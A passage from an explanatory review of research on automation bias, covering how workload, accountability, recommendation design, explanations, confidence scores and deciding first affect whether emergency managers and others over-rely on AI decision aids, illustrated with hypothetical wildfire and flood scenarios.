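Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the task most like incident command. They had people match missiles to missions, a problem similar to assigning crews to parts of a fire. Under time pressure, the planners used the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how the planners solved the problem. Together, the studies suggest that hurried people use a tool more, and that the effect on accuracy depends largely on how good the tool is.

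### Workload and difficult cases

Not all studies find that workload and task difficulty make automation bias worse. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not make either mistake more common, although the researchers had expected them to.

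Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. People using the software may already have been checking so much less that interruptions could reduce it little further. This would reconcile the results, but it is a guess. The prescribing result also needs to be considered alongside the life-support experiment, where people checked less thoroughly as the faults became more complex.

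A complicated case differs from an ambiguous one. The life-support readings always plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, however many a student had to open. A mammogram or a smoky drone picture may remain unclear even to someone who examines it carefully. In the inequality, complexity raises C and ambiguity lowers d. Both should discourage checking, but these experiments did not vary ambiguity on its own, so its effect is an inference.

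*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* argues that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. It adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If the same holds in emergency management, operators would be most likely to miss a hazard when their map shows no warnings. The claim about shifts is plausible, but people who know they are tired may take extra care.

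### Inexperience and self-doubt

Experience helped in the pathology study, as it did in the mammography experiment. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15. Reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 on the zero-to-one scale with each step up, or nearly 0.2 from the bottom band to the top. However, the bottom band had only two people. The scale also measures how far people moved towards the AI, whether or not it was right, so lower reliance among experienced participants may include some rejection of good advice.

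Experience does not necessarily protect people from automation bias. In later work by Mosier, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience in a job may teach people to question bad advice, but also that the equipment rarely misses anything.

The pathologists who had been more confident working alone relied on the AI a little less, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. It fits the drone experiment, where participants who were unsure of their first answer gave it up more often. But pathologists who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, or trusting it may have led them to agree. In either case, a commander's confidence after seeing the tool's map is poor evidence that anyone has checked the map.

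### Accountability

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports two early simulator experiments on automation bias, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors.

Imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance in a study by Mosier and colleagues, but pilots who reported their own sense of accountability did check more. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case stressing accountability to a careless pilot would achieve little.

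Later experiments also had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 undergraduates on a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among participants whom the researchers held accountable. In *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on choosing job candidates with AI, people told that they were responsible for the decision clicked on one detailed level of information an average of 14.5 times, compared with 12.5 in the control group, but individuals varied so much that this difference means very little.

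An agency can hold people accountable for the outcome or for the process they followed. In the simulator experiments, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but the experiments did not compare this with accountability for outcomes. There is reason to expect different effects, because judging commanders only by outcome can make it safer for them to agree with the machine, while requiring them to explain which evidence contradicted the tool gives them a reason to look for such evidence.

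### Fluent, confident text

A language model can present a wrong answer in polished prose that conveys more confidence than the answer deserves. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found that the studies he reviewed had not tested the idea directly. Qazi's first trial does not settle the question, because the researchers varied whether the advice was correct and did not compare confident with hesitant wording.

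The effect of tone may depend on the user's personality. Lee and See describe older findings that software using phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. It is unclear whether this holds for current language models. If it does, blunt advice might persuade the assertive officers whom an agency expects to challenge it.

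Researchers could directly test whether confident wording makes emergency managers miss more errors. They could give two groups the same wrong situation report, worded confidently for one and tentatively for the other, let both consult the original messages, and count how many errors each group caught. They would also need to include correct reports, since tentative wording might lead people to reject those.

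### Twelve hours on a wildfire

A hypothetical shift shows how the conditions might combine. An incident commander takes charge of a wildfire at seven in the morning. A fire-spread tool forecasts the fire's path and recommends which zones to evacuate, and a language model summarises radio reports. No study has measured deference in these exact conditions, so even the entries marked "measured" below come from other kinds of work.

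| Time | What happens | Expected deference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The commander learns that the tool has been right for three days | High | Measured: trust rises with correct advice. Longer runs did not produce more errors over a few hours |
| 09:20 | The tool places the fire's edge half a mile from where a crew can see it | Falls and stays lower | Measured: one visible failure reduced later errors |
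| 11:00 | The shift is quiet, but checking one canyon means reaching a lookout and comparing two weather stations | Rises for the canyon | Measured: complex checks were slightly less complete. The effect on a fire forecast is inferred |
| 13:40 | The wind changes, two new fires start and three radio channels are busy | Probably rises | Mixed: the attention account predicts it, but interruptions had no effect in prescribing |
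| 14:00 | The commander has ten minutes to decide whether to clear a road | Rises | Mixed: rushed pathologists relied more on AI but did not reverse correct judgments more often |
| 16:30 | The language model turns sixty radio reports into one confident page | Probably rises | Inferred: fluency lacks a direct test |
| 18:30 | The commander is tired and the tool shows no warning for the canyon | Uncertain, possibly high | Inferred from claims about long shifts and "normal" results |

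Suppose one of the sixty reports mentioned smoke in the canyon and the summary left it out. At half past six, the tool's map and the summary both show the canyon as quiet. To find the missing report, the commander would have to suspect an omission without any sign of one on the screen, then reread the afternoon's messages. Trust in the tool, workload and the effort of checking all make that less likely. The morning's mistake is the commander's main advantage, because it may have left a habit of checking.

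The new commander who takes over at seven in the evening did not see that mistake. The handover notes might mention it, but reading about a failure may do less to prevent over-trust than experiencing one. All the engineering students who used the life-support aid had heard that it could be wrong, but those who had never seen it fail accepted its wrong diagnosis more than four times as often as those who had.

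## Should a system recommend an action or only describe the situation?

A recommendation usually helps people more than a description when the system is right, and misleads them more when it is wrong. The better choice therefore depends on how reliable the system is and whether anyone has time to check its output. A description can also mislead people, because software that highlights some facts draws attention away from others.

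### One flood map, four designs

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and acting. It can vary within a single task. Suppose the emergency manager in the invented flood must decide which of twelve districts to evacuate. The same tool could present its output in four ways, listed from least to most automated.

| Design | What the screen shows | What the manager still has to do |
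|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Gauge readings, the rainfall forecast and a log of emergency calls | Work out which districts will flood, then decide |
| Highlighted risks | The same data, with Millside in red | Judge how serious the risk is, check the other districts, then decide |
| Ranked options | A list of districts with Millside first and Ferry Lane ninth | Compare the options and choose |
| Single recommendation | An instruction to evacuate Millside | Accept or reject it |

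With raw data, the manager could see the rising gauge at Ferry Lane, but would have to pick it out from the other readings. In the other three designs, the tool's outdated terrain map determines what stands out. If the highlighting coloured each district by its gauge reading instead of by the tool's forecast, Ferry Lane would turn red.

A description can also act as a recommendation, as the false engine-fire message did for the pilots who shut the engine down. If a map shows a 95 per cent chance that Millside will flood tonight, most emergency managers will conclude that they should evacuate it, even if the software doesn't recommend it.

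### Where to land when Hamburg closes

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these designs in a study of 32 professional pilots from German airlines. Each pilot flew a simulated Airbus A320 through three emergencies and chose an airport to divert to. A tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Each group of eight pilots used a different version of this display.

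In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic. Many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which had filled up in the real incident behind the scenario. All the pilots had heard that the AI used only the information shown in the table. Zhang and colleagues counted choosing Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliance.

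| Version | What the AI added to the table | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, once the emergency began | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Coloured warnings about each airport throughout the flight, but no recommendations | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
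| Both | Hints in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant (P = 0.02). The groups were so small that one pilot's choice changes a group's rate by 12.5 percentage points. By the same test, two equally safe designs would produce a gap as large as six pilots against three about one time in six. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations increased over-reliance, but it doesn't establish that hints, with or without recommendations, are safer than recommendations alone.

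The last column complicates the result further. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, and did not mention traffic. Five pilots without AI cited traffic, compared with two who had recommendations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recommendations may have done harm partly by ranking Hanover first, not only by stopping pilots from thinking about traffic.

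The recommendations version offered up to three airports, so it was closer to ranked options than to a single recommendation. This weakens the case for the proposal by pilots' associations that AI should present only options. All the options came from one scoring formula that ignored traffic, so a longer list would not have accounted for it either.

Hints without recommendations could mislead pilots too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots without AI mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all, but many of those who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. A flood map that colours every damp road red could similarly steer evacuees away from a usable route.

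Recommendations did not save more time than hints. After an engine failure, pilots chose an airport about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than without AI, a difference of borderline significance, and 99 seconds sooner with hints. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, also a borderline result. Many pilots with both had used the hints to prepare a plan, which the recommendation then confirmed, while those with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

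An emergency office might therefore save time by keeping its flood map open on ordinary days, so that staff already know which districts look vulnerable. But that knowledge can go out of date, as it did for pilots who spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine and then had to work out their position again before choosing an airport.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having scattered information in one table, which even the version without AI provided. Emergency offices also have information scattered across separate systems, so showing the gauge readings and the call log together may help operators more than any advice based on them.

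### Ice on an aircraft

An earlier experiment separated description from recommendation more cleanly. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where ice had formed on the aircraft, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice on the wings or tail. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

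Status displays, which describe the situation, and command displays, which recommend an action, both helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid. Inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

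Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report some of the stall rates, though they don't specify which display the figures describe. Pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. If those rates apply to an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, the overall stall rate is

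0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39 per cent

That is higher than the 30 per cent without any aid. To break even, an aid must be right at least

L / (G + L)

of the time, where G is the reduction in stalls when it is right and L is the increase when it is wrong. Here G is 12 points and L is 59, so the aid would need to be right about 83 per cent of the time. This assumes that pilots would respond to a better aid in the same way. They might follow it more readily, which would increase both G and L.

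Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when pilots must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences, or when there is more time to decide. These conditions can conflict in an emergency. If a dam is about to fail, operators must act immediately, but sending residents along the wrong road could kill them.

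### Trauma teams

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found more support for recommendations. In an online experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, they listened to a roughly 90-second spoken report, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

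Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones as the report went on. In the remaining six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had finished. Nine of the 12 recommendations assigned to each participant were right.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
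| Information alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants given both information and recommendations clearly did better than those without AI. The experiment was inconclusive on whether information alone was better than no AI, and on whether adding recommendations was better than giving information alone. Neither kind of support significantly changed how long people took to decide.

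In this experiment, under-reliance was a larger problem than over-reliance. Participants changed only two of 31 correct answers to wrong ones after seeing a wrong recommendation. After seeing a correct recommendation, they corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers.

This is probably due in part to the recommendations arriving late. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Others had already made up their minds. A system could give its advice sooner, but it would then have less information and be wrong more often. The same would be true of an incident commander's software, since the first radio reports from a fire are usually incomplete.

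The main comparison may also overstate how much the recommendations helped. Participants chose most of their final answers while the report was still playing. Of those early answers, 64 per cent were right in the cases where a recommendation would follow, compared with 55 per cent in the cases with information alone, even though the two displays were the same up to that point. Part of this gap arises because answers that participants changed after seeing the recommendation no longer count as early. The rest may be due to chance or a different mix of cases.

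The order of events may help explain why the trauma result differs from that of the flight-diversion study. Most clinicians had formed a view before they saw the advice. In the Hanover scenario, the two pilots who received recommendations and thought of traffic had both set the AI's list aside and generated their own options.

### Do taller trees fall harder?

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

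Failures did the most harm when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. On the flood map, that is the step from highlighting risks to ranking options. Only six of the experiments included this step, and fewer still measured how well people took over after a complete breakdown. A breakdown is more like a storm cutting off the flood tool than the tool recommending the wrong district. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment was one of the six, so it and the meta-analysis are not independent evidence.

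Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four gave little support for the predicted trade-off. They then tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. They reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and that they handled failures no worse.

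Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that guided operators through procedures kept working. More help from working software could well make a broken valve easier to manage. They added that the experiment may have had too few crews to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

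The reply is persuasive about the nuclear experiment, but the objection that most of the evidence comes from students still stands. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the question open for real workplaces. The meta-analysis gives emergency agencies a reason to test what happens when a recommendation tool fails, but they can't use it to predict how large the effect will be.

### When the advice is nearly always right

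The case for recommendations is strongest when a system is very reliable. Suppose that, compared with a description, a recommendation produces 10 more correct decisions in every 100 when the system is right, and 30 fewer when it is wrong. The recommendation improves accuracy if

r × 10 > (1 − r) × 30

where r is the share of advice that is right. With these invented figures, it does so whenever the system is right more than 75 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it adds 9.5 correct decisions per 100 and loses 1.5. An agency that withheld the recommendation to prevent automation bias would then be making its decisions worse.

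This argument has merit because users need skill and time to act on a description. Information alone did not clearly help the trauma clinicians. A county emergency manager rarely orders an evacuation and may not be able to decide quickly enough from twelve gauge readings.

The answer could change if the lost decisions were missed evacuations, which do more harm than needless ones. For the same reason, there is a very strong case for letting a tool recommend action if it reliably catches floods that people would miss.

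Even excellent advice can affect what people do next. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania tested this with about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. In some games, an action signal showed players the best move at critical moments. In other games, an attention signal indicated only that the moment was important, and in others players had no help.

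Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. With attention signals, players also played better on later moves. Both signals were better than no help. Poulidis and colleagues think players who received the answer thought less and were less prepared for the position it led to. The best move may also have depended on a follow-up the player could not find.

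An evacuation is similarly a series of decisions. An emergency manager who accepts a recommendation to evacuate Millside must then choose routes, open shelters and decide what to do if a bridge floods. Someone who has worked through the reasons for the order may be better prepared for those problems. Chess is easier, though, because both players can see the whole board and no lives are at risk while they think.

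Attention signals gave the expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players benefited less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help. Poulidis and colleagues also favour action signals when speed is critical or people cannot give the decision enough attention, provided the advice is reliable.

### Which design for which decision?

No experiment has compared all four designs using emergency managers, dispatchers or incident commanders as participants, so the following choices are judgments based on evidence from other work.

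| Design | Decisions it seems to suit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Events outside the conditions in which the agency tested the tool, such as a flood after a new embankment | Staff have the time and skill to interpret it |
| Highlighted risks | Choosing evacuation zones with hours to spare, or buildings to inspect after a storm | The display includes evidence that does not come from the tool's own forecast |
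| Ranked options | Assigning crews, buses or shelter places among known alternatives | Users can see and change the criteria |
| Single recommendation | Responding to a suspected cardiac arrest, or clearing a zone below a failing dam | Delay is likely to do more harm than a false alarm, and the agency has tested the tool on similar events |

A suspected cardiac arrest is the clearest case for a recommendation, because the dispatcher has little time and the response is standard. This holds only if the service has enough crews to cover the false alarms. A system may also be right to recommend evacuating the area below a dam if officials did much of the thinking beforehand by drawing the zone and choosing the routes.

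If the river at Millside will take six hours to rise, an emergency manager has time to compare the forecast with the gauges and ring someone in each district. The system could highlight risks to help the manager decide where to look first, then show a ranked list once those checks are done. If the flood will arrive in twenty minutes, a recommendation is easier to justify, even though the manager is less able to catch its mistakes.

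Ranked options work better for allocating buses than for choosing evacuation zones because the important criteria for buses are easier to list. In the diversion study, some pilots edited the AI's criteria when they disagreed with its ranking. An emergency manager could likewise tell the software that a bridge has closed. Editing the criteria would not help with a factor nobody thought to include, as happened with traffic at Hanover.

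For damage assessment, the threshold for highlighting buildings matters as much as the choice of design. Zhang and colleagues describe a system for pathologists that marks many possible tumour sites, so that finding no tumour at any of them is good evidence that the rest of the image is clear. Storm damage software could likewise mark many buildings that are only possibly damaged. Inspectors would spend more time on sound houses and might eventually start ignoring the marks, but they would have better grounds for leaving an unmarked street until later.

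## Do explanations, confidence scores and deciding first reduce over-reliance?

All three designs can help people catch wrong advice, but none does so reliably. Explanations help when they make advice quicker to check, and otherwise they tend to make people agree with it more. Confidence scores help if they are usually high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, which is hard to achieve for rare disasters. Deciding first, by recording one's own judgment before seeing the machine's, helps people catch more wrong advice but may also lead them to reject more correct advice.

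### Explanations that increase agreement

An explanation shows why a system gave its advice, for example by highlighting the words or the parts of an image that influenced it most. In theory, users who see poor reasoning will reject the advice. If the flood tool showed that it had chosen Millside because the land there is low, the emergency manager might remember the new embankment.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this theory with 1,626 online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions. In earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI had been much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made them agree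 with it more would have raised their scores.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89 per cent of the time without an explanation and 88 per cent of the time with an explanation of the AI's answer. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, so the extra correct decisions and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on them unaided.

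Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They may have suspected that an answer was wrong without being able to work out the right one.

Explanations can fail to reduce over-reliance even when they show the AI's fault. Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in 13 American states in 2022 and early 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. For each of nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

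Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations did not undo the harm, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

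To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice the highlighted feature, recognise that it was irrelevant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Likewise, an emergency manager who saw the terrain at Millside highlighted would have to know that the terrain had changed.

These experiments are several years old, and language models can now explain their advice in fluent prose, but newer studies suggest that this has not solved over-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied on the right ones more than the wrong ones. When a language model added explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and their accuracy did not change. The explanations also caused large swings in decision times, which would matter in a dispatch room.

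*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without a written explanation and 37.7 per cent with one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

Specialists may also gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a picture of what had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

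The type of explanation may matter. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting house prices. A standard display of the factors behind the AI's estimate tended to pull people towards that estimate, but a redesigned display did not.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they have little reason to read it. In the earlier inequality, an explanation helps only if it lowers C, the effort of a check.

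They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick the correct exit of a maze from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace the words onto the maze. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this followed the wrong advice.

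People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the argument that low stakes in laboratory studies exaggerate over-reliance.

A maze is an unusually favourable case because people can check the answer by following the route. Nobody can check a flood forecast this way, since the water has not arrived yet. The closest equivalent for Millside might be to draw the predicted path of the water over a current map of embankments and mark every place where the two cross, so that the manager could see the problem in seconds. But a county with such a map should also give it to the flood tool, so this kind of display is most useful for information the tool cannot yet take in.

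### Confidence scores

Users can tell from a confidence score which advice to check, provided that the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. The table shows 100 invented forecasts from each of two flood tools that report the same confidence.

| Stated confidence | Number of forecasts | Right, calibrated tool | Right, overconfident tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 |
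| 70% | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

An emergency manager who accepts the forecasts marked 90 per cent and checks the rest will accept 5 wrong forecasts from the calibrated tool and 15 from the overconfident one. Nothing on the screen will show the difference.

A useful confidence score must be calibrated and must also separate the stronger forecasts from the weaker ones. The first tool is right 76 times in 100, so it would still be calibrated if it put "76%" on every forecast, but the manager would not know which ones to check.

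In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much confidence labels affect people's decisions. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle alone, they saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had answered about 26 per cent correctly.

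Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. The odds in the table are the ratio of harmful responses to helpful ones, so odds of 1 mean the two were equally common.

| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
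| Odds of dropping a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Misleading labels made both kinds of error more common, especially under-reliance. People who had the wrong answer usually kept it when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. A flood tool that understates its confidence could therefore do serious harm, because managers might dismiss its correct warnings.

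The 20-point gain is probably larger than real confidence scores would produce. The calibrated labels in this study always matched whether the advice was right, whereas a real forecast marked 90 per cent should be wrong one time in ten. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the gain may be due to differences in the puzzles' difficulty.

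Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to name plants and animals with the help of ranked suggestions from an image-recognition model. People who saw only the suggestions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who also saw the model's actual probabilities. Both groups did worse than they would have by always choosing the model's first suggestion, which would have been right 59 per cent of the time.

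### Why calibration is hard for rare disasters

Developers calibrate a confidence score by checking it against past cases with known answers. Bansal and colleagues found that their language model's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, and corrected them using a separate set of reviews. A county may have only a handful of past floods to calibrate with.

If a tool's 90 per cent forecasts really are right 90 per cent of the time, the share that proves right in n past forecasts will usually fall within about

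2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

of 90 per cent. With 1,000 forecasts, this margin is about 2 percentage points. With 100 it is 6 points, and with 10 it is roughly 19. A county with ten past forecasts therefore can't tell a well-calibrated tool from one that is right only three-quarters of the time. Forecasts for twelve districts in the same storm add less information than their number suggests, because a single fault can spoil all of them.

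Pooling floods from many counties would supply more cases, but the result would describe an average county. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe the same difficulty in hospitals, where calibration can worsen when patients differ from those in the model's training data. The embankment at Millside creates such a difference, and because the tool's calculation omits it, the tool might give its wrong forecast 95 per cent confidence.

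An independent rating may avoid some of this. The physicians in Qazi's second trial did better when they saw a traffic-light rating from three other language models instead of the one giving the advice. For floods, an agency could run a second model with different terrain data. It could also replace the percentage with a plain record, such as "right in 8 of 10 similar floods, none since the embankment was built". No experiment described here tested that wording, but it would at least show the manager how little evidence there is.

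### Deciding first

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make users think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists examples from those fields, including checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to name an alternative diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

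| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause and think in general than for having them decide first.

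Overall accuracy barely changed because people made less use of right advice. By a rough calculation from the published averages, they picked the right ingredient in 72 per cent of the meals where the AI was right if they saw its advice at once, and in 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. It improves overall accuracy if

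(1 − r) × 19 > r × 5

where r is the share of advice that is right. That holds only if the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, people who behaved the same way would make about four fewer correct decisions in every 100. An agency might still accept that loss if the errors its staff caught were missed evacuations.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. If an agency lets its staff choose between screens, they may choose the one that leads to more over-reliance. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

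### What happens after the first answer

People may abandon a right answer when an AI contradicts it, even if they recorded that answer first. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46 per cent). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42 per cent). They gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, so deciding first had not made them good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

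Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six kinds of extra help. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels, but not in the group that had to consider questions from the AI. The questions prompted people to reflect on the suggestion, but also gave them the most to read and think about. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment is weak evidence that confidence levels work better than questions.

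Other people cling to their first answer. Researchers measure how far someone moves towards advice as

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the average at about 0.3. If the advice is independent and about as reliable as the person's own estimate, W should be around 0.5.

Suppose an emergency manager expects the river to peak at 3.0 metres, the tool forecasts 4.0 metres and the embankment is 3.4 metres high. If the manager moves 30% of the way towards the tool's forecast (W = 0.3), he or she settles on 3.3 metres and orders no evacuation. Moving halfway (W = 0.5) would raise the estimate to 3.5 metres, and the manager would expect water to come over the embankment.

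The trauma clinicians who decided before seeing the recommendation corrected few of their wrong answers. Cadets in an experiment covered in the next section also decided first, and often rejected correct advice.

Helping people reach a better first answer may be more promising. In the experiment in *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, people making a high-stakes decision received the information a recommender system used to generate its options, so they could build their own picture of the situation. This improved their awareness and performance and reduced over-reliance. They could also tell when to trust the system.

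For an emergency manager, this would mean seeing the tool's rainfall data, gauge readings and the date of its terrain map. The date might reveal the problem at Millside, but only to someone who knew when the county built the embankment. The resident's call from Ferry Lane would still be missing, because the tool never used it.

### Under a countdown

Of the three designs, deciding first has been tested most directly under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people followed a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation straight away, some saw them only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and others had a random mix.

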